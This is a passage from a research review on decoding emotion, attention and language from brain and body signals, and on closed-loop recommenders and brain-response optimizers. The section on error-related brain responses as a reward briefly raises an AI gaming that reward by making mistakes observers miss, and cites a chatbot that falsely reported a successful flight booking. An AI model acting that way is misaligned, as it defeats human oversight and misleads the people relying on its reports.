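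Even the lower figures probably overstate how well these headsets detect flow. Participants rested with their eyes closed, which changes the EEG by itself, and the forehead electrodes sit close to the muscles of the eyes and face, so the decoder may have learned to detect open eyes instead of flow. A harder test would be to distinguish absorbing play from boring play.

In studies of attention, accuracy drops more steeply when a decoder is used on new people. In *Subject-Specific Analysis of Self-Initiated Attention Shifts from EEG* (2026), a decoder distinguished two kinds of attention shift well above chance within a person, but stayed at chance on people it was not trained on. *Decoding Selective Auditory Attention to Musical Elements in Ecologically Valid Music Listening* (2025) reports that the listener whose attention was easiest to decode with a personal model became the hardest when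 the model was trained without that listener's data.

*Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a decoder that identifies emotion with 88.69% accuracy in people who were not in its training data. It was tested on SEED, a standard dataset in which 15 people watched film clips chosen to be positive, neutral or negative, so chance is 33%. But everyone watched the same clips, and each clip had a fixed emotion label. A decoder could therefore get the label right by recognizing which clip was playing, without detecting what the viewer felt.

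Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, measured how much this matters by holding out people and clips together. They ran three published decoders on SEED and on FACED, a dataset of 123 people and 28 clips. Accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points once the test clips were new. They also repeated the tests with shuffled training labels, which contain no information. These are the FACED results for telling positive from negative clips, always on unseen people, where chance is 50%:

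| Decoder | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The shuffled scores exceed 50% because each method selects its best training round using the test data. On new clips, two of the three decoders did essentially no better than the shuffled scores, while MSHCL kept an advantage of almost 16 points. So EEG carries some information about emotion that transfers to new people and new material, at least with the 30 scalp electrodes used here. An affective-signal recommender would need that kind of transfer because it has to judge reactions to items that nobody has labeled.

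### Arousal from the heart and the skin

Sweat glands respond to the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action. Skin conductance therefore rises with arousal, whether the person is thrilled or afraid. Heart rate also rises with arousal, as well as with physical exertion such as climbing stairs.

In *Introducing WESAD*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) used chest and wrist sensors to record 15 people as they sat quietly, watched funny clips, and, to induce stress, gave a speech and did mental arithmetic under observation. On people whose data was not used in training, the best classifier separated stress from the other two conditions with 93% accuracy and distinguished all three with 80%. Stress took up less than a third of the recordings, so a classifier that always answered "not stressed" would have been about 70% accurate.

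A public speech is a strong stressor, and the stress of a tense email would presumably be harder to detect. But detection is not always easier in the laboratory. Beiramvand and colleagues describe an earlier study that used heart-rate variability to classify flow, and it classified flow better in people doing their ordinary work than in people matching invoices in a laboratory. They also note that combining heart data with other signals has given more reliable results. In *egoEMOTION*, signals from the camera glasses predicted emotion better than the physiological sensors did.

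### The dispute over faces and voices

Software can measure a scowl accurately and still misjudge whether the person is angry. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to a person's emotion. It reports that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions also vary with culture and situation.

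Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) defend a stronger link between facial expressions and emotions in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used neural networks to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur on the same kinds of occasion, with about 70% of these associations preserved across 12 world regions. However, nobody asked the people filmed how they felt, so the study links expressions to occasions rather than to feelings.

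Both findings can be true, because an expression can carry information on average while any single face remains ambiguous. The ambiguity matters a good deal for a job applicant whom an employer judges on one interview. It matters less for a recommender that learns from millions of sessions, because a weak average link can improve its recommendations overall even if it often misreads individuals.

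The same difficulty applies to voices, and training data can hide it. RAVDESS, a widely used collection that Livingstone and Russo published in 2018, contains recordings of 24 professional actors performing emotions on request. Listeners who heard only the sound identified the intended emotion about 60% of the time. A classifier trained on such clips learns how actors perform anger, which may differ from how an angry customer sounds on the phone.

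### Movement from the wrist

Decoders that read the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist (wrist EMG) can work well on people they weren't trained on. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes decoders trained on recordings from thousands of people. They recognized new users' gestures and handwriting with more than 90% accuracy. New users wrote 20.9 words a minute by moving their fingers as if they held a pen, and tuning the decoder to the individual improved handwriting recognition by 16%.

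Recognizing gestures with a wristband is easier than reading an inner state because a muscle amplifies the nerve's command, and because the researchers know which gesture they told people to make. Nobody can label trust or boredom with the same certainty. The wristband results therefore provide little evidence of how well a sensor can read an inner state, even though some statutes classify both kinds of signal as "neural data".

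### Words from brain scans

The most impressive results come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses a helmet-like scanner to detect the magnetic fields of active neurons. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, describes Brain2Qwerty, which Meta's researchers tested on 35 skilled typists in Spain. Each volunteer memorized a short sentence and typed it without seeing the letters. The decoder guessed each character from half a second of brain activity around the keystroke, and a language model corrected the guesses. With a 306-sensor MEG scanner, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. An earlier version of the work, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), reported error rates of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*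 reports that a second version, announced in June 2026, works in real time with up to 78% accuracy.

Brain2Qwerty has a layer fitted to each participant, so it needs recordings from the person whose brain activity it will decode. Participants also had to type, and a good part of what it decodes is the brain's command to the fingers. A keyboard would record the resulting keystrokes with almost no error.

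Decoding what a person hears is harder. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a decoder using MEG picked the right three seconds of speech from more than a thousand candidates in up to 41% of cases. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) reports that with ten guesses allowed, the best result was 70.7% with MEG and 25.7% with EEG. Producing the words without a list of candidates is harder still. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best earlier word error rate for whole sentences at 88%. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that decoding words jointly raised accuracy from 9.5% to 22.3% on a task in which the decoder knows when each word occurred.

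Researchers have so far been unable to decode silent thought. *Decoding silent reading* describes a 2025 study that recorded one person at length with EEG and MEG, using a vocabulary of five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The decoders identified words the person was reading 30–40% of the time, mostly from activity in the visual cortex. When the person said the words inwardly, accuracy stayed at about chance with every method the researchers tried.

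Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, can recover the gist of a story but not its exact words, partly because each image mixes the effects of several seconds of speech. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained each participant's decoder on 16 hours of listening. Decoders trained on other people did barely better than chance, and participants could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. According to 2plus2's *Слова без голосу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, an updated decoder needs about an hour of personal training instead of most of a day. Reading language from the brain without surgery still requires a room-sized scanner and a cooperative participant.

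### Trust in a music recommender

Two other studies recorded people's brain activity while they responded to recommendations. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) came mainly from researchers at Sony. They recruited 30 adults and analyzed data from 28, recording brain activity with a 64-electrode EEG cap and pupil size with a camera. About three months earlier, the participants had rated 64 songs, so the researchers knew which ones each person liked.

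Each participant then used three simulated recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the screen showed the recommender's prediction of whether the participant would like or dislike it. The three recommenders were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and nobody told the participants which was which. Participants rated every excerpt from 1 to 9, and after every tenth excerpt they rated their trust in the recommender.

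Trust followed accuracy within the first ten songs. A "dislike" message also lowered ratings of songs the person had liked by 0.78 points, and a "like" message raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. A further analysis compared each song's rating with its rating under the 50% recommender, and found that "dislike" messages lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more when they came from the accurate recommender than from the inaccurate one. People may have shifted their answers toward the message without enjoying the music any differently. Still, this is evidence from real people that a recommender can shift stated preferences without a brain sensor.

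To estimate what participants expected, the team used a standard model of learning. After each song, the expected rating V for that type of message moves toward the actual rating R:

V ← V + a(R − V)

The learning rate a grows after surprises. In the fitted model, when the recommender was accurate, people expected songs announced as "like" to score 1.30 points higher than songs announced as "dislike". With the 20% recommender, they expected "like" songs to score 0.47 points lower, so they had learned, without being told, that its "dislike" messages predicted songs they would probably like. Pupil measurements were consistent with this. With the accurate recommender, pupils were wider when a liked song followed a "dislike" message than when a disliked song did, and with the inaccurate one the pattern reversed.

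The brain signal matched trust poorly. While the message was on screen, EEG power at 4 to 8 cycles a second over the front of the head was lower with the 80% recommender than with the other two. But it did not distinguish the 50% recommender from the 20% one, though participants clearly trusted the 50% recommender more. Cheung and colleagues suggest that this rhythm reflects uncertainty, which is greatest when a recommender is right half the time.

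The team pooled trials from all participants and looked for average differences. They did not build a decoder that infers trust, despite the paper's title, so there is no accuracy figure for a single moment or a new person. A company could also predict trust from data it already has on how often its recommendations turn out to be right.

### Four kinds of product recommendation

In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues (2025) built decoders. Twenty-one people took part, and the team analyzed 32-electrode recordings from 19 of them. In each of 120 trials, the participant read a shopping query, saw one to three products that matched it, and then saw a recommended product. The recommendation was an exact match, a substitute, a complement (such as track pants for someone searching for running shoes) or an irrelevant product.

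The decoders had to tell two categories apart, so chance was 50%. When trained and tested on the same person, they averaged between 52% and 55% at best, depending on the pair of categories. That is statistically better than chance but would be of little use in a shop. The team also reports averages of up to 60% after dropping people whose models performed near chance, about 40% of people in some comparisons. Selecting people by their results raises the average even if the differences between them are partly luck.

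For people the decoders had not been trained on, the average ranged from 42% for exact matches against substitutes to 64% for complements against substitutes. The second pair had been among the hardest to tell apart when the decoders were trained and tested on the same person, and Koutroumpas and colleagues call the reversal unexpected. The team also gave the decoders blends of many trials to reduce noise, whereas a live recommender would have to work from a single glance at a single product.

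When asked directly, participants put 71% of products in the correct one of the four categories, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their median relevance rating was 5 out of 5 for exact matches and 1 for irrelevant products. The study shows that brains differ, as claimed in its title, but EEG did far worse than a direct question at finding out whether a shopper wants a product.

### Brain signals against clicks and viewing time

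Companies rarely ask users about their reactions, and users rarely answer, so the practical test is to compare brain and body signals with the behavior a service already logs. *EEG-SVRec* (2024) comes closest to making this comparison. Thirty students watched short videos on a phone while wearing a 62-channel EEG cap, for a total of 3,657 viewings. The researchers trained five standard recommender models to predict likes and six self-reported reactions, first using only user and video IDs and then adding EEG.

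They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a video the person liked above one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5. For likes, adding EEG raised the simplest model's score from 0.715 to 0.731. It changed the other four models' scores by less than 0.007, and one of those fell. Across all 35 combinations of model and reaction, adding EEG raised the score in 29, and 11 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was for pleasantness, where the score of a model that had done badly without EEG rose from 0.586 to 0.625.

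So the brain recordings added something, but usually not much. The comparison also favors EEG in one respect, because the cap recorded each person while they watched the video, and by then a real service would also know how long they watched. In the same data, the share of a video that a person watched correlated with their interest (0.52) and their immersion (0.50). A company would want to know how much EEG adds once viewing time is in the model, but the researchers did not test this.

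*Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* (2025) tested how accurately these signals could show whether a person was looking at the object they were searching for. Gaze length alone gave 70.8% accuracy and EEG alone gave 72.5%. Combining EEG with eye data raised accuracy to 78.9%, which suggests that the two sources contained different information.

The best evidence for the view that brain data is uniquely revealing comes from cases where behavior is missing or ambiguous. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) used EEG to estimate how useful people found search results they never opened, which leave no reading time to measure. Koutroumpas and colleagues point out that a long look can mean either interest or confusion. Brain responses may also help predict how large groups will behave. *ViASNet* (2026) lists several studies in which EEG recordings helped predict the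 commercial success of movie trailers. Unlike a click, a brain response is hard to withhold, and people may not know they have given one.

The opposing case is that the effects are small. Most of the impressive figures for emotion and attention shrink under stricter tests, while clicks and viewing time are cheap to collect, plentiful and already good enough to run large businesses. Predicting brain responses instead of measuring them has not yet helped either. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) used an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to a video without scanning anyone. The model's predictions added nothing to what position in the video and simple picture and sound features already explained about which moments viewers replayed.

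The sceptics are right about a stranger who wears a consumer headset for an hour, but it is less clear that they are right about an owner who wears one for years. *Decoding silent reading* describes a model trained on 49 hours of EEG from one person, and its accuracy was still rising as hours were added. Someone who sleeps in EEG earbuds records that much in about a week, although none of it while reading.

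## Experiments in which a system adapts to the signal

In a closed-loop experiment, what a person sees or hears next depends partly on the recording, whereas in a decoding study researchers choose it beforehand. People may enjoy a playlist that adapts to their brain activity simply because they like the songs, so researchers need to test whether they enjoy it more than a similar playlist chosen without using that activity. Most of the systems described here have not been tested this way.

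### A music recommender driven by a headband

Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues (2026), in *EE-Motion*, present a website that recommends music using live EEG. A visitor picks up to ten favorite tracks and puts on a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four electrodes. The system then works as follows:

1. The headband samples each electrode 256 times a second, and software keeps the latest four seconds.
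2. The software flags electrodes that behave oddly and filters out frequencies below 1 and above 40 cycles a second.
3. It estimates the power in the theta, alpha and beta bands, and averages each over 20 successive readings to smooth out sudden jumps.
4. It computes two indices from the left (L) and right (R) forehead electrodes, where α and β are the alpha and beta power:

   valence index = log(α_R / α_L)

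   arousal index = (β_L + β_R) / (α_L + α_R)

5. A fixed S-shaped function converts each index to a number between 0 and 1. Together the two numbers give a point on a plane, with valence (unpleasant to pleasant) on one axis and arousal on the other.
6. The recommender averages the numerical profiles of the visitor's favorite tracks, combines the result with the point on the plane, and ranks a catalog in which every track has its own valence and arousal values. The visitor gets a new top ten.

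Alpha power tends to fall where the cortex is more active. More alpha on the right than on the left therefore suggests that the left side is more active, a pattern that some earlier studies link to pleasant feelings. If the right side has twice as much alpha power as the left, the valence index is log 2, or about 0.7. The S-shaped function has the same coefficients for everyone, so it doesn't account for differences between people. Forehead muscles also produce activity in the beta range, so a frown could register as arousal.

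The system uses the EEG as context. No part of the system learns from it, and Roccotelli and colleagues don't set a mood for the music to produce. The only feedback is that the music may change the listener's EEG, and therefore the next list.

In their evaluation, a full cycle on a laptop took less than 125 milliseconds, the time between EEG updates. They measured ranking quality with a standard score between 0 and 1, which rises when the tracks a listener actually chose appear near the top of the list. One recommender model scored 0.0231 with the live layer and 0.0236 without it, and another scored 0.0164 with it and 0.0148 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the live layer did no detectable harm to ordinary recommendations. But the paper reports no study of listeners, and there is no evidence yet that anyone prefers these lists to lists steered by random numbers.

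The software would make that test easy to run, because the recommender accepts any pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and a visitor without a headband can drag a cursor across the plane instead. Researchers could compare the headband with the cursor and with a point that moves at random.

Roccotelli and colleagues call the two indices "physiological proxy indices rather than validated emotion recognition", and their ethical statement describes the signal as a means of steering recommendations. The disclaimer is scientifically fair, but the coordinates steer the music whether or not they track a feeling. A law that applies only to "emotion recognition" would need to specify whether the term covers such a system. The platform deletes all EEG data after each session.

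### Music chosen to raise pleasure

Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) tried to produce chills, the goosebumps or shivers that accompany intense pleasure in music. Their study, *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, tested listeners and included a comparison that isolates the effect of the signal.

Twenty-four volunteers wore earbuds with an EEG electrode in each ear. They listened to three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen. The team then fitted two models for each person. A sound model predicted the person's pleasure from a song's acoustic features. An EEG model estimated whether the person was listening to their own choice or someone else's, which the team treated as high or low pleasure.

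The sound model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. Each playlist had seven songs of 90 seconds, starting with one from the middle of the ranking as a baseline. In the adaptive playlist, the EEG model estimated the listener's pleasure during each song, and the software retrained the sound model on that estimate and ranked the songs again. A matching playlist drew from the top of the original ranking and ignored the EEG. The team also built two playlists from the bottom of the ranking, one adaptive and one not, to reduce pleasure. These are the averages for the 20 people with usable ratings:

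| Playlist | Chills | Rated pleasure (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, using EEG | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Raise pleasure, ignoring EEG | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Lower pleasure, ignoring EEG | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Lower pleasure, using EEG | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The adaptive pleasure-raising playlist clearly beat the adaptive pleasure-lowering one on both measures. The EEG's contribution is the difference between the top two rows, which was not statistically significant on either measure. For rated pleasure, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.6 points worse to 22.5 points better, so a sample of 20 people was too small to distinguish a useful improvement from none.

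Adapting to the EEG did make a clear difference to one measure, the pleasure decoded by the EEG model, which the system also used to choose songs. A manufacturer that tracked only decoded pleasure would have recorded a success. So would one that tracked only slow waves in a sleep device tuned on them, even when memory did not improve.

Kondoh and colleagues interpret their results more favorably because the adaptive playlist beat the pleasure-lowering playlists on many ratings, while the matching playlist rarely did. This evidence is indirect, since one comparison can reach significance and another narrowly miss it even when the two playlists work equally well.

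There is also some doubt about what the EEG model learned. It classified 74% of held-out samples correctly, but the samples were four-second windows that overlapped by half, and the team divided them at random between training and testing. With a similar split, another network classified "emotions" in signals recorded from watermelons. The team's check with shuffled labels can't rule out that the model recognized stretches of the recording, because shuffling the labels one window at a time also breaks up those stretches. People also knew the songs they chose, so the model may have picked up familiarity as well as pleasure. Everyone on the team works for VIE, the company that makes the earbuds.

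The pleasure-lowering playlists served as a comparison, but they also show that the same sensor and software can be used to raise or lower pleasure. The team only had to pick songs from the other end of the ranking.

*MindMelody* (2026) generates new music instead of choosing from a catalog. It estimates valence and arousal from EEG, passes them to a music-generating model, and updates the music as the EEG changes. *Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) needs only a heart rate and 26 tracks of known tempo. The user selects relaxation or exercise, and a language model picks a track. It looks for a tempo at or slightly below the resting heart rate for relaxation, and a faster one for exercise. The system averages heart rate over a whole recording session, so it can't respond to changes during the session.

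### Images steered toward a target

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, tried to find the image that would bring a person's EEG as close as possible to a chosen pattern. If u is an image, g(u) the EEG it evokes and f a program that extracts features from the EEG, they look for the image that maximizes

sim(f(g(u)), y*)

where y* is the target pattern and sim measures how closely two sets of features agree.

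Training an image generator normally requires knowing how a small change in the image would change the score. Nobody can calculate that for a living brain, so the system uses trial and error. It shows a few random images and scores the EEG response to each. It then makes images similar to the highest-scoring ones more likely to be selected, mixes and mutates their features, and uses an image generator to produce new candidates. A statistical model fitted to the earlier scores estimates which changes are likely to raise the score.

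Most of the tests used a computer model in place of the brain. The model predicted EEG from images with a correlation of about 0.33, close to the maximum of roughly 0.39 that noise in the recordings allows. With this model, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the team identified the best step afterwards.

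Ten people then each memorized a picture and looked at a series of generated images while their EEG guided the next ones. They rated how closely each image resembled the memorized picture, and the ratings rose over ten steps. The EEG-based scores agreed with these ratings, but only after the team excluded four of the ten people for poor recordings. The team documented no numerical threshold for exclusion. The experiment compared later images with earlier ones, so it doesn't show how well the system would have done with somebody else's EEG.

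A separate task aimed to improve people's mood, using their own ratings instead of their EEG to guide the images. Average ratings on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy) rose from 0.45 to 0.60. This self-reported increase is the paper's most direct evidence that a loop can change how people feel.

Li and colleagues also note that quite different images can produce similar EEG signals. A designer may therefore produce the target pattern with an image that has the wrong effect. A company could also report that its product produced a certain brain pattern without knowing what the person experienced.

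### Brain signals in search

Most research on brain signals in search uses them to work out what a person wants. In *Cross-Sensory Brain Passage Retrieval* (2026), EEG replaces the typed query. The system records EEG while a person reads or listens, and a neural network converts the recording into a point in the same mathematical space as a collection of text passages. The search returns the passages closest to that point.

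*Towards Brain Passage Retrieval* (2024) reviews older systems that used brain activity as feedback on what the user had just seen. One predicted which terms were relevant to a person 17% better than its baseline. Another recommended documents directly from brain signals recorded during ordinary reading. The paper also describes a more laborious method, in which each letter on a virtual keyboard flickers at its own frequency and the user spells out a query by looking at the letters.

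These systems resemble EE-Motion in using the signal as context. A search engine that ranks passages by their fit to an EEG query gains nothing by altering the user's brain activity. The risk is more that, if needs for information could be predicted outside the laboratory, a service could present an answer or an advertisement before the person had decided to look for anything. The 2024 paper also describes research in which the need for information was recognizable in brain activity before people could put it into words, and a study that predicted such needs with 90% accuracy during question-answering tasks.

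### The brain's error response as reward

When someone sees a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called the error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is attractive for training robots because it is involuntary, so a person can give feedback just by watching. Many earlier systems needed calibration for each user, and they mostly treated the response as a yes-or-no signal of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that treating it as yes-or-no discards much of the information it contains.

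*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a probability instead. A decoder estimates how likely it is that a human observer would see the robot arm's current action as a mistake. The researchers turn that estimate into a reward and add it to the reward for completing the task:

r = r_task + α · r_brain

The weight α sets how much the observer's brain counts. The comparison is a robot that learns from the task reward alone:

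| Weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

With a moderate weight, the robot succeeded more often than without the brain signal. With the heaviest weight, it took more efficient paths than the comparison robot but completed the task less often. These results are consistent with the observer's reaction being a useful but imperfect proxy for success. But the evidence is weak, because the spread around each success rate was between 0.32 and 0.45, larger than any of the differences.

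This is the clearest laboratory case of a brain response serving as a reward, and the robot is supposed to learn something harmless. The worry is that a machine can avoid an observer's error response either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the observer doesn't notice. A software agent has far more chances to make unnoticed mistakes than a robot arm in plain view, as in the case of the chatbot that falsely reported a successful flight booking.

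### Steering a brain without a sensor

All of these systems need a sensor on somebody, but an encoding model lets researchers show optimized content to people whose brains they have never measured. They scan a small group, fit a model that predicts the brain's response to any text, image or video, and then search for content with a high predicted response.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used sentences to control activity in the language network, a set of regions in the left half of the brain that respond when people read or hear language. Earlier researchers had used a similar approach to control activity in the visual system of monkeys.

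Five people lay in an fMRI scanner and read 1,000 varied sentences of six words each. The team averaged their language-network responses to get one number, y, for each sentence. They also ran the sentences through GPT2-XL, an early language model, and recorded the activity of one internal layer as a list of numbers, x. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that

ŷ = w · x + b

came as close as possible to the measured responses, with a penalty that kept the weights small. On sentences that they had left out of the fitting, predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.38. Because of noise in the scans, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56.

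The team then computed ŷ for about 1.8 million sentences from nine large text collections. They kept the 250 with the highest predictions ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new participants read these, mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the drive sentences produced an 85.7% higher response and the suppress sentences a 97.5% lower one.

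Those percentages depend a good deal on the experimental design. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one type, the drive response was 12.9% higher and the suppress response 56.6% lower. The direction was the same in both designs, which is the more important result, but quoting only the larger figures exaggerates the effect. The model also predicted average responses better than responses to individual sentences. For single sentences, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the new participants' responses, and at 0.30 when the team counted only the original, ordinary sentences.

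The team also tried rewriting random sentences step by step, instead of searching for sentences, to push the predicted response up or down. They tested the results on two people. The rewritten sentences raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it. Tuckute and colleagues think this is because many of them resembled lists of words, which were absent from the model's training data. An optimizer that can write its own content can produce inputs for which a model's predictions are wrong.

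One of the drive sentences was "Turin loves me not, nor will." A typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." The network responded strongly to sentences that were surprising and not quite well formed, probably because they take more work to understand. A strong response doesn't mean that the reader liked, trusted or believed the sentence, so an advertiser that maximized activity in this network would get strangely worded copy, not necessarily persuasive copy. To manipulate anyone this way, a company would need a brain response that tracks an inner state it wants to influence.

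Still, the sentences the model chose moved brain activity in the predicted direction in three new readers who had contributed no data to it. A law on neural data could protect the five people whose scans trained the model, but it would give later readers no grounds to object, since a company can choose sentences for them without collecting any data about their brains.

### Meta's models of the brain's response to video

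Tuckute and colleagues predicted one number for each short sentence. *TRIBE* (2025), from researchers at Meta, predicts activity across the whole cortex from a video's images, sound and transcript. It took first place among 263 teams in Algonauts 2025, a competition to predict brain responses to films.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe its successor, TRIBE v2. They drew on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The model learned from 25 people whom researchers had scanned at length, and the team tested it on the other 695. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response to the same material. That was about twice the figure for a typical participant's own scan. In other words, the model was a better guide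 to the average viewer than most actual viewers were, partly because any single scan is noisy.

The model can also adapt to an individual. After the team trained it on at most an hour of a person's scans, its predictions for that person were two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained on that person alone. Accuracy rose steadily with more training data, with no sign of leveling off. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't predict behavior, which is what an advertiser would want to know.

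Meta AI announced TRIBE v2 in March 2026 in *Introducing TRIBE v2* and has published the model's code and weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can now do the search that Tuckute and colleagues did, with video instead of sentences. The model can also be used to generate content, as in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which creates images and video to find out what the model predicts each brain region will respond to. According to the paper, a pretrained image generator can distort such results, since one that has learned to draw faces may produce a face whatever the region responds to.

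*Ad Brain Scorer*, a public web tool, runs advertisements through TRIBE v2 and sorts the predicted activity into seven categories, each scored between 0 and 1. It describes scores over 0.5 as above-average engagement but notes that they are computed predictions, not brain measurements. A consultant in search-engine optimization (SEO) describes a similar tool in *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model into a Free SEO Tool*. The post also says that Meta's license forbids commercial use. That license covers only this model, and a company with its own scans could train another.

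So far there is little reason to think such scores predict what audiences do. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, which used the original TRIBE, found no link between the predicted signal and replays. With 48 videos, it could rule out a correlation above about 0.14, but not a very small effect. The predictions also had no significant relation to a video's views or likes, though that comparison was weaker because every video in the sample was already popular.

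The study also shows how a buyer of such a tool could be misled. The researchers trained a program to predict replays from TRIBE's output, and it reached an apparent correlation of 0.47 on new videos. But a program that ignored the brain predictions and guessed the average replay curve of the other videos did equally well, because replay curves have a similar shape whatever is on screen. A vendor who hadn't made this comparison could find the same 0.47 and advertise it in good faith.

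### Forecasting a market from a small scanned group

Real brain scans have a better forecasting record than predicted ones. The YouTube study reviews work from the 2010s in which researchers scanned a small group and used its brain responses to forecast what a much larger population would do. In research from 2012, activity in the brain's reward regions helped predict which songs would become popular. Studies from 2017 did the same for crowdfunding success and for how widely readers shared *New York Times* articles. In this work, brain activity forecast outcomes better than the participants' stated preferences alone.

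Several things could explain why TRIBE's predictions did not do the same. The earlier studies mostly forecast which whole item would succeed, while the YouTube study focused on moments within a video. The earlier studies also relied heavily on the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep inside the brain, and the original TRIBE covers only the surface. TRIBE v2 does predict deep regions, but only about a third to a half as well as the cortex. The YouTube study favors another explanation, that a model trained to predict the average response smooths away the variation between people and moments that a forecast depends on.

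The researchers tested that idea by training a separate encoder for each of several scanned people and measuring how closely the encoders' predictions agreed from moment to moment. They measured agreement because an earlier study had found that viewers prefer material that makes their brain responses rise and fall together. Agreement had no relation to replays either (correlation −0.04). The encoders were not very accurate, so the test doesn't settle whether agreement between viewers' actual brain responses would have been related to replays.

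A company can use a scanned group much as it would a focus group, to choose among existing songs or trailers. Using the scans to write new songs would be riskier for the company, because a forecast that works on ordinary songs can fail on songs made to score well on it. The systematic sensor errors in the theoretical examples cause the same problem. If the forecast still worked on songs made this way, a few dozen volunteers could help shape what millions of people who never wore a sensor hear.

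### After the session ends

The strongest evidence in this research is that researchers can select content in advance to raise or lower a brain response for a few seconds in readers they have never scanned. The evidence that live feedback from listeners' own EEG improves their experience is much weaker. In both cases, researchers measured the effect during the session or immediately after it.

None of the experiments described here tested whether a system that adapts to brain or body signals while pursuing a commercial objective has lasting effects on people's preferences or wellbeing. Kondoh and colleagues came closest on wellbeing, by asking people after each playlist whether it had reduced their stress. The adaptive playlist designed to raise pleasure averaged 63 out of 100, against 53 for the matching playlist that ignored the EEG, but the difference was not significant. All the playlists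 together took about 40 minutes. The system's objective in that study was the listener's pleasure, whereas a streaming company might reward the same system for hours of listening or renewed subscriptions, which could favor different songs from the ones that give listeners chills.

Longer-lasting effects may be possible. Kondoh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who did not at first enjoy music came to enjoy it more when altered sound strengthened the neural markers of pleasure. Their symptoms of depression and anxiety also eased. If the change in taste lasted, it would count as an induced preference shift, though presumably one that most participants welcomed.

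A proper trial would run for months and randomly divide owners of EEG earbuds into three groups. The music would adapt to the listener's own EEG in the first group, adapt to a recording of someone else's in the second, and not depend on brain signals in the third. The system would be rewarded for listening time in all three. Everyone would choose music without recommendations and answer questions about mood and sleep before the trial, and again some weeks after the researchers switched the adaptation off. The company that sells the earbuds could run most of this with a software update, but it would have little commercial reason to pay for the final round of questions.

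## Observation of deployed systems: what companies sell and what they do with the signals

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, analyzed 271 neurotechnology companies and found that the industry has shifted toward consumer products since 2018. Large technology firms have entered the industry by buying smaller companies. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reports that Facebook (now Meta) paid about $1 billion in 2019 for CTRL-labs, which made a wristband for controlling computers, and that Snap bought the headband maker NextMind in 2022.

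The best-known products mostly sense or adapt. Companies rarely describe anything that amounts to optimizing on the wearer:

| Product | Signal | What it does with the signal | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurable headphones | EEG | Senses, and reports focus to the wearer | Nobody; the wearer decides what to do |
| Emotiv headsets | EEG | Senses, and passes readings to apps | Whoever writes the app |
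| Meta Neural Band | Wrist EMG | Senses gestures and carries out commands | The wearer, one gesture at a time |
| Muse headband | EEG | Adapts audio during meditation and sleep | The wearer picks a session; the company defines success |
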